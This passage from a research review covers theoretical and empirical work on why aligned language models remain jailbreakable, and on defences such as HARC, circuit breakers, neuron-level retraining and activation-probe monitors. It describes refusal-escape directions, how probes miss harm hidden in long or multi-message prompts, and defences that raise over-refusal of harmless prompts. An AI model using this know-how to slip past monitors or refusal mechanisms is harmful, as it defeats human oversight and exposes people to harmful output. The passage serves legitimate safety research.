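The theorem needs two more assumptions. P₋ must have an average score no higher than some negative number γ after every possible prompt. The two parts must also remain distinguishable, so that as P₋ writes more text, the average KL divergence between their predictions for the next sentence stays above a fixed amount β. Then, for any positive ε, some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε, and the prompt needs no more than about

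(1/β) (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences.

Suppose α is one in a million and β is 2. Each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies the odds in favor of P₋ by e², or about 7.4. After seven sentences the odds are roughly even, and after ten they are about 485 to 1. If further training makes α a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs only three or four more sentences. If α is exactly zero, the formula gives an infinite length and the theorem no longer guarantees a jailbreak.

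Wolf and colleagues extend the result to three common safeguards. If the developer adds a system prompt, the amount of text the attacker needs grows in proportion to the prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's own refusals are evidence for P₊, so the attacker must write more to outweigh them. If the developer samples n answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs just (log n)/β more sentences, which is 2.3 for 100 answers in the example. The first two extensions need further assumptions about how P₋ and P₊ are related.

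Ordinary safety training seems to leave harmful answers possible. The exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends on its rating. This factor can be extremely small but never zero. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, call such training "support-preserving". They also found that allowing safety filters more queries to the model reduced the rate of harmful answers, but the rate levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence that some harmful answers will always remain, because they identified harm by keywords, and a safe answer can contain the same words.

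Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion with a different proof. They split a prompt into a concept, such as a tutorial on making a bomb, and a query, the wording around it. The attacker can change only the query. They prove that jailbreaks cannot be prevented in this setting, but they assume that safety training does not eliminate the harmful answers learned in pretraining. Neither proof therefore rules out preventing jailbreaks by removing the capability.

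### Whether real models are such mixtures

Wolf and colleagues' theorem assumes that the model is a mixture with a component that consistently behaves badly, so a non-zero probability of bad behaviour is not enough. For example, the theorem doesn't apply to a model that ignores its prompt and writes a harmful sentence 1% of the time. No part of that model behaves badly consistently, and no prompt makes a harmful sentence more likely.

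Real models respond to their prompts, but they can also stop partway through a harmful answer and refuse, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did. Recovery training makes this more common. If a model reliably abandoned harmful text of every kind and length, it would have no part that behaves badly after every prompt, and the theorem would not apply to it. Current recovery training falls well short of this, especially when the prefill is long.

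Wolf and colleagues tested their theory on Llama-2-13B-chat, using two behaviours, agreeableness and opposition to immigration. They could not extract P₋ from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used its sentences as prompts. For agreeableness, they estimated that about three sentences would make the unmodified chat model start to behave badly, and it did so after a similar number. A standard system prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

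They also estimated that β was a fifth as large in the pretrained model as in the chat model. They conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to evoke with the right prompt. For example, suppose training reduces α from one in a hundred to one in a million but raises β from 0.4 to 2. The number of sentences needed to reach even odds then falls from about 12 to 7. The estimates come from a fine-tuned stand-in for P₋, so this remains speculative.

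These experiments measured the attitudes a model expresses, but a harmful request usually calls for a long, accurate answer, and the theorem covers only the next sentence. Orgad and colleagues' results are closer to that case. Longer prompts were more effective, which is consistent with the theorem, but going from 16 examples of compliance to 256 only doubled Llama-3.1-8B's harm score. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β is between 5 and 20, in which case a few sentences should have been enough. They allow for slower growth if P₋ and P₊ become harder to distinguish as the prompt gets longer.

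### Refusal-escape directions

In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) look for the weakness in the network itself. They start from a harmful request that the model refuses and ask whether small changes to the input can make the model answer while it still interprets the request as harmful. The input is a point X in the space of embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer.

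The harm-sensitive subspace, U, contains the directions in which a small change to X affects the model's reading of harm. A small change perpendicular to U leaves that reading intact. The target behaviour is a direction Y in the final activations that separates answering from refusing. To connect the two, Chen and colleagues use the Jacobian J, a matrix of derivatives that converts a small change in the input into the resulting change in the final activations. Its transpose works backwards, so JᵀY is the input direction in which a small step affects the target behaviour most. Subtracting the part of it that lies in U leaves

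R = JᵀY − proj_U(JᵀY).

This leftover component, R, is the refusal-escape direction. If R is nonzero, a small move along it changes refusal without changing perceived harm, and if R is zero, no small change can do this.

Suppose a model has a two-dimensional representation space, with a harm direction of (1, 0) and a refusal direction of (0.9, 0.436). Their cosine similarity is 0.9, and the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to the harm direction is (0, 0.436). A request at (4, 0) has a harm reading of 4 and a refusal reading of 3.6, so a model that refuses above a refusal reading of 2.5 refuses it. Moving the request three units down the second axis, to (4, −3), lowers the refusal reading to 3.6 − 1.308 = 2.292, so the model answers, although the harm reading is still 4. Moving directly against the refusal direction would achieve the same drop in the refusal reading in only 1.3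 units, but would also lower the harm reading to 2.8.

Some leftover is almost inevitable. If the harm reading is a single number, R is zero only when harm and refusal depend on the input in exactly the same direction. A 20-token request to Llama-3.1-8B has 81,920 input coordinates, so an exact match is very unlikely. The size of the leftover matters more. If the similarity in the example were 0.99 instead of 0.9, each unit of movement along the second axis would change refusal only about a third as much. Models represent harm and refusal separately, which suggests that the leftover could be large, but researchers measured that separation in internal activations, not in the input space.

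### Where the leftover comes from

Chen and colleagues trace R back through the network to particular operations. Attention and MLPs contribute to R, but training can adjust them directly. The other three sources are harder to remove.

Normalisation rescales each token's vector according to its overall size, so the strength of one signal depends on all the others. Suppose the first coordinate of (3, 4) represents harm. Dividing by the vector's length gives 0.6 for that coordinate. If unrelated text changes the vector to (3, 10), the same harm signal falls to 0.29.

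Residual connections add a layer's output to its input, so information about harm reaches the sum both directly and through the layer. If the input represents harm as (1, 0) and the layer adds (0, 1) in response, the combined signal lies along (1, 1). Anything else that changes the second coordinate can interfere with that signal.

The third source is a mismatch at the end of the network, where the choice between answering and refusing depends partly on factors other than perceived harm. Chen and colleagues connect this mismatch with competing objectives. For example, a demand for an agreeable opening can make the model more likely to answer even though the request looks no safer.

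### The trade-off with helpfulness

Attention and MLPs would have to cancel the leftover from these three sources while also producing ordinary helpful answers. Chen and colleagues prove that these two jobs can conflict. Their proof uses a property of analytic functions, a class of very smooth functions that includes polynomials. If a polynomial equals x² everywhere between 0 and 1, it equals x² for every x, so it cannot equal x³ between 2 and 3. Similarly, if the modules exactly cancel the leftover around harmful requests, that determines what they do around harmless ones in the same connected region. If helpful answers require anything different there, no setting of the weights can do both.

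The trade-off depends on a condition, and Chen and colleagues say they have not proved that every real model meets it. A bigger limitation is that the theorem requires exactness. A polynomial can come within a millionth of x² on the first interval and of x³ on the second. A network might likewise make the leftover too small to exploit, with no noticeable loss of helpfulness. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that partial suppression may be enough, and their theorem does not establish a minimum loss of helpfulness for it.

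*On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) proves a different trade-off. If a system may produce only safe distributions of answers, its divergence from what the user wants is at least

min D_KL(P_user ‖ Q), taken over all safe distributions Q.

But this minimum is zero when what the user wants is already safe. The theorem therefore describes the helpfulness a model is meant to lose by refusing harmful requests, and doesn't show that the model must become less helpful on harmless ones.

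### What the experiments add

Chen and colleagues tested their account on Qwen3-4B and 14B, Llama-3.1-8B, and Gemma-3-4B and 12B. For each model and each of five attacks, they collected 100 harmful requests that the model refused and jailbreak versions that it answered. They aligned the tokens the two versions shared, filled the gaps with all-zero embeddings, and interpolated linearly between them. The escape direction accounted for nearly all the local change from refusing to answering, and the final mismatch contributed most consistently.

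However, the team never measured perceived harm independently. They assumed that refusal of the plain request depends mainly on perceived harm, so they used the input direction that most affected refusal of that request as the harm direction. This direction is zero at the positions of the jailbreak's added tokens. They therefore treat any effect of the added text as leaving perceived harm unchanged, even if the text changes how harmful the request seems.

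Three of the attacks keep the original request and add text around it, so the method should attribute all of the change to the escape direction regardless of what the model computes. The other two rewrite the request, so their results are not guaranteed in the same way. But in a space with tens of thousands of dimensions, most changes are nearly perpendicular to any one direction.

The path between the two versions is more informative. The Qwen3 models stopped refusing many requests within the first 5% of the path, while Llama and Gemma typically stopped between 20% and 60% of the way. Qwen3's refusals therefore seem more sensitive to small changes in the embeddings. But the judge counted any non-refusal as a success, and a user can't type a point 5% of the way towards a new token. Users can only change whole tokens, and every token that lowers refusal might also change the harm reading.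 Chen and colleagues leave it to future work to compare successful jailbreaks with failed ones and to test whether suppressing the escape direction prevents jailbreaks.

The theory also covers only jailbreaks that preserve perceived harm. *HARC* compared three attacks and found that only a role-play prompt suppressed refusal without lowering perceived harm. PAIR lowered perceived harm instead, and an attack that disguises requests as code lowered both perceived harm and refusal.

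### Existence and cost

A proof that a jailbreak exists doesn't show how hard it is to find. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) argues that one adversarial prompt implies infinitely many, because an attacker can keep adding harmless text and telling the model to ignore it. Real models accept only a limited length of text, so the number is finite, and the added text might make the attack fail. Even a vast number of jailbreaks could be a tiny share of all prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 200 tokens. If 10⁹⁰⁰ of them were jailbreaks, random guessing would succeed on average once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. Attackers do much better than random guessing, by a margin that depends on the model and their access to it.

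Wolf and colleagues also prove that most sufficiently long prompts sampled from P₋ will work, but such samples are hard to get. They got theirs by fine-tuning the model to behave badly, and an attacker who can do that doesn't need a jailbreak, because the fine-tuned copy will already misbehave. An attacker could instead fine-tune an open-weight model and try its text on a closed one, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this will work. Chang and colleagues trained models identically apart from the random seed, and even these were vulnerable to different prompts.

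*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are computational limits on how well filters outside the model can catch harmful prompts and answers. A prompt can hide its content in a form that the model can decode but a filter with less computing power can't. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that the jailbreaks people actually use are hard to filter.

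The practical evidence is compatible with all of these theorems. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, but its experts took far longer to find one for some models than for others, and the theorems place no upper limit on that time.

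## Defences built on these explanations

If researchers have found the mechanism behind a jailbreak, repairing it should stop the jailbreak. But a drop in attack success is weak evidence for the explanation, because almost any extra training on refusals makes a model refuse more. A defence supports its explanation only if it works better than the same training without the part the explanation suggested. The model must also keep answering harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would show the same drop.

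### Two defences from 2024

Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training both act on a model's activations as well as its outputs. Circuit-breaker training pushes the activations for harmful content away from their original values and keeps those for ordinary content in place, so a harmful answer should become incoherent even after a jailbreak has started it. Latent adversarial training disturbs the activations during training and teaches the model to behave safely anyway, so the model should also withstand prompts that cause similar disturbances.

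In later tests, circuit breakers protected some models much better than others. *HARC* reports that, on a harm scale from 0 to 1, they lowered the average score under four attacks from 0.43 to 0.12 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 0.63 to 0.51 in Qwen2.5-7B. Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGUARD*, tested a different attack, which circuit breakers stopped completely in the same Llama model but hardly affected in the Qwen one. Both teams trained the circuit breakers themselves, so badly chosen settings may explain some of the weakness. Neither team tested latent adversarial training.

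### Coupling recognition to refusal

Models represent harm and refusal separately, so a jailbreak could suppress either one. *HARC* measures successful examples of three attacks along the harm and refusal directions. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Attack | Harm reading in the prompt | Refusal reading in the prompt | Both readings during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | High | Low | High |
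| PAIR | Lower than for harmless requests | High | High |
| CodeAttack (requests disguised as code) | Low | Low | Weaker |

The researchers conclude that successful jailbreaks suppress refusal before the answer begins, but their result for PAIR contradicts this, because the refusal reading was high and the model still answered. The pattern was also less clear in Qwen2.5-7B, where role play and PAIR left both readings moderate to high.

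For the last column, the team computed new directions from the first 32 tokens of answers. The harm direction was the difference between harmful and harmless answers, and the refusal direction was the difference between refusals and harmful answers. The team interprets the results to mean that the model detects harm in what it is writing, but the refusal signal arrives too late to change the answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* similarly reports that models' internal safety signal grows stronger as a harmful answer gets longer.

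As with other harm directions, the high readings may reflect the subject of the answers as well as their harmfulness. In one late layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the two answer directions had a cosine similarity of 0.69, so the refusal reading may partly duplicate the harm reading.

HARC (harmfulness-and-refusal coupling) trains the model to show both signals whenever a request is harmful. For each harmful request, it minimises

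L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refusal),

where p_harm and p_refusal are the cosine similarities of the model's activations to the two directions, and m is 0.5. If a request has a harm reading of 0.6 and a refusal reading of 0.1, the loss is 0.4, all of it from the weak refusal signal. For harmless requests, the training penalises any positive reading. It applies the same rules to the answers, trains the model to write refusals, and penalises changes to its harmless answers.

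Training strengthens both signals in the hope that an attack that suppresses one will leave the other intact. Despite the name, this formula does not make either signal depend on the other.

The test prompts did not appear in the training data. An AI judge rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the team rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.29 doesn't mean that 29% of attacks succeeded.

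| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.470 → 0.060 | 0.748 → 0.140 | 0.785 → 0.008 | 0.605 → 0.047 |
| Persuasion | 0.655 → 0.010 | 0.728 → 0.040 | 0.788 → 0.005 | 0.647 → 0.095 |
| Nested fiction | 0.245 → 0.010 | 0.637 → 0.010 | 0.213 → 0.000 | 0.208 → 0.013 |
| CodeAttack | 0.350 → 0.290 | 0.417 → 0.340 | 0.688 → 0.242 | 0.632 → 0.438 |

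Resistance to CodeAttack improved least in every model. The map predicts this because the attack leaves little of either signal for the training to strengthen. Mismatched generalisation also predicts it, if the training data contained few requests disguised as code.

The team also left out parts of the training to find out what coupling contributes. These are average scores for PAIR, persuasion and CodeAttack.

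| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 0.631 |
| Refusals only | 0.180 | 0.312 |
| Refusals, with a penalty for changing harmless answers | 0.233 | 0.400 |
| The same, plus coupling in the prompt | 0.120 | 0.147 |
| The same, plus coupling in the answer | 0.113 | 0.217 |
| The same, plus both | 0.120 | 0.173 |

At least half of the improvement comes from ordinary refusal training. Coupling then removes about half or more of the remaining harm, so working on these two directions helps. The results give less support to the idea of a late refusal signal. Against PAIR, coupling in the prompt did slightly better than coupling in the answer in Llama (0.08 versus 0.11) and clearly better in Qwen (0.08 versus 0.21). Coupling in the answer should have worked best, because PAIR hides the harm in the prompt and reveals it in the answer.

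Li and Kim (2025), in *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals*, also try to make the model use what it recognises while it is answering. They argue that ordinary training teaches a model to judge safety only implicitly, and that competing objectives dilute the signal it learns. They therefore train the model explicitly to classify text as safe or unsafe. The classification influences the model's attention and choice of words, and the model reassesses both the request and its own answer whenever necessary. Li and Kim report much better resistance to a range of attacks with less than 20% extra computation. An explicit judgement should help when a model recognises harm but fails to act on it, though it can't help if the classification is wrong.

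### Repairing the heads behind one weakness

Models that refuse a harmful request will often answer it when the user rephrases it as a question about the past. Park and colleagues started with this one known weakness and searched four models for attention heads that mattered when the rewording worked but not when it failed.

Switching these heads off reduced the attack's success, while switching off random heads made a difference of only one or two percentage points. The team then learned a scaling vector s for each head and multiplied it, number by number, with the head's output H:

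H′ = H ⊙ s.

If a head outputs (2, 3) and s is (0.1, 1), the result is (0.2, 3), which weakens the first component and keeps the second. Finally, the team fine-tuned the model on refusals with the scaling in place and then removed it. The model could not rely on the vulnerable heads as usual during this training, so it should have learned another way to refuse.

| Attack success rate | No defence | Heads off | Heads rescaled | After fine-tuning |
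|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 29% | 13% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 41% | 37% | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38% | 34% | 26% | 19% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28% | 22% | 17% | 9% |

Switching these heads off prevented fewer than a third of the successful attacks in every model, so the heads are not the whole cause. Rescaling worked better, but the team had trained the scaling vectors to produce refusals, so the vectors may push the model towards refusal as well as correct a fault.

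Park and colleagues describe the heads as detectors of grammatical tense. In Llama, a probe on the best head distinguished past from present 76.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also report that the repair improved this detection, citing a head whose accuracy rose from 71.9% to 73.4%. These figures all match multiples of 1/64, so the rise may be only one more correct answer out of 64.

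### Spreading refusal across more neurons

Refusal in many models depends on a small set of neurons or a single direction, which makes it easy for someone with the weights to remove. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) try to make refusal less concentrated. They identify the neurons that respond most differently to closely matched harmful and harmless prompts, then train the model with DPO while switching these neurons off in stages, starting with the most important. By the end, the model has to refuse without any of them. They then switch the neurons back on, so the model should have both its old means of refusing and some new ones.

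Training used only 2,000 examples, half of them safety preferences and half harmless requests. The table shows results before and after this training. The first three columns give average StrongREJECT scores, and the last gives the average success rate of ten kinds of jailbreak prompt.

| Model | Neurons deleted, method 1 | Neurons deleted, method 2 | Refusal direction removed | Jailbreak prompts |
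|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.50 → 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 42% → 13% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.84 → 0.03 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48% → 18% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.79 → 0.37 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53% → 33% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.89 → 0.44 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 69% → 27% |

The researchers had used the first deletion method to choose neurons for training, but they reran it on the trained model, so it could find new targets. Tripling the number of deletion rounds raised the scores only to between 0.25 and 0.39.

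A comparison in Gemma-2-2B tests the explanation more directly. The same preference training alone lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.52, and adding the switching off of random neurons lowered it to 0.50. Switching off all the safety neurons at once lowered it to 0.38, and switching them off gradually lowered it to 0.23. Most of the drop to 0.23 therefore depended on disabling the safety neurons specifically, which is good evidence that reliance on them had made refusal fragile.

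It's less certain that refusal is now widely spread, because Dashtbani and Dmitrienko did not measure its distribution and removed only one refusal direction at a time. In Winninger's tests, Qwen3-8B mostly withstood the removal of one direction but not of five.

### Monitors that read activations

A monitor reads the model's activations and lets the company's software stop the answer, so it doesn't depend on the model to refuse. Like Latent Guard, it can catch a request that the model represents as harmful but would still answer.

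Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's version for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe computes a score z for each token as the model works, and the system averages it over recent tokens so that one stray word doesn't trigger an alarm. The training data label only whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. During training, the loss at token t therefore has the weight

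w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z_s / τ).

With τ = 1, tokens scoring −4, 0 and 3 get weights of about 0.001, 0.05 and 0.95. Training then barely penalises the probe for scoring the first token of a harmful exchange as harmless.

When the probe's score is high, a separate language model classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. The combination works better than either part alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. In a month-long trial on real traffic from December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system needed 3.5% as much computation as Anthropic's earlier classifiers.

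Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking this system and found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. None of their jailbreaks got detailed answers to all eight target questions. At the rates for the two previous designs, they would have found about two serious vulnerabilities, so the result is only weak evidence that the new system is more robust. It is better evidence that Anthropic greatly reduced the compute its defence needs without making it noticeably weaker.

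Probes can miss harmful requests hidden in long prompts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the prompt missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of those hidden in very long prompts. For example, if ten harmful tokens score 5 and the other 9,990 score −1, the average is about −0.99, which looks harmless. A probe that takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens gives 5 and flags the prompt.

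A probe of this design missed only 3% of attacks in long prompts, but 26% of those spread over several messages and 42% of those that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as an ordinary text classifier, missed 14% and 21% of the latter two types, respectively. Sending the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain to Flash produced fewer weighted errors than using either alone. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

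Probes can also react to the wrong features. In *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*, a remark about taking a food delivery through an emergency exit set off a probe for high-stakes situations, and jokes about serious subjects lowered its score.

Newer monitors can follow long agent sessions. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built one for Reflection AI's Beam-501B-A23B. It carries a memory from token to token and was trained on labels for over a million individual passages, instead of one label per conversation. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for the language model Kimi K3. Running it on an extra graphics processor reduced Beam's output speed by only 0.6%.

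The team also replayed attacks that had beaten Beam's own safeguards. The share of all attempts that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, and most detections came before the answer began. This would be expected if Beam recognised harm in requests that it went on to answer. However, a monitor trained on a million labelled passages may instead have learned to identify harm from other information in the activations. The attackers also had no feedback from the monitor, so they could not adapt to it. Even so, the monitor missed at least one successful attack in 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour.

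Activation monitors are now in commercial use. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed systems in which a probe does the initial screening. According to *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*, OpenAI's new monitoring also uses activation classifiers.

### Unseen attacks, over-refusal and fine-tuning

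The HARC team compared several defences on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows their average harm scores under the four attacks, their refusals of harmless prompts that sound alarming, and roughly how many harmful examples it took to undo them.

| Training | Harm score | Harmless prompts refused | Examples needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.430 | 10.9% | – |
| Refusals only | 0.157 | 23.9% | 160 |
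| DPO | 0.067 | 48.8% | – |
| Circuit breakers | 0.120 | 11.3% | 400 |
| Representation bending | 0.078 | 87.8% | Not undone |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 160 |

HARC has the best balance between safety and usefulness of the defences discussed here, but it reduced usefulness more in the larger models. On a second set of harmless prompts, refusals rose from 2.0% to 7.4% in Llama-3.1-70B and from 2.7% to 14.8% in Qwen2.5-72B. The team did not test HARC against attackers who knew how it worked.

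ASGuard, Park and colleagues' method, also helped against attacks it was not trained on. In Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the success rate of adversarial suffixes from 15% to 1% and of an attack using logical notation from 30% to 15%. But the model's refusals of difficult harmless prompts rose from 28.9% to 66.8%, so the wider protection may come largely from refusing more prompts in general. In some models, ASGuard was still better than plain fine-tuning. In OLMo-2-7B, plain fine-tuning with a large share of past-tense refusals stopped the original attack about as well, but the model then refused 91.8% of the harmless prompts, compared with 69.2% after ASGuard.

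Addition by Subtraction had little effect on over-refusal, which stayed between 1% and 4% in all four models. This test was easier, with only 100 prompts from a benchmark that also supplied 150 training examples. In Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers did slightly better against jailbreak prompts (16% attack success, compared with 18%) but gave almost no protection against the second method of deleting neurons, with a score of 0.79.

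Fine-tuning remains the hardest attack for these defences to withstand. The HARC paper suggests that its defence has few side effects but is easy to undo because it changes only a small part of the model's activations. Representation bending survived fine-tuning, but it left a model that refused almost everything. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko excluded fine-tuning attacks from their study. A monitor can't stop someone who has the weights, because they can run the model without it. Filtering the pretraining data withstood far more fine-tuning, because it keeps much of the dangerous knowledge out of the model and so leaves less to recover.
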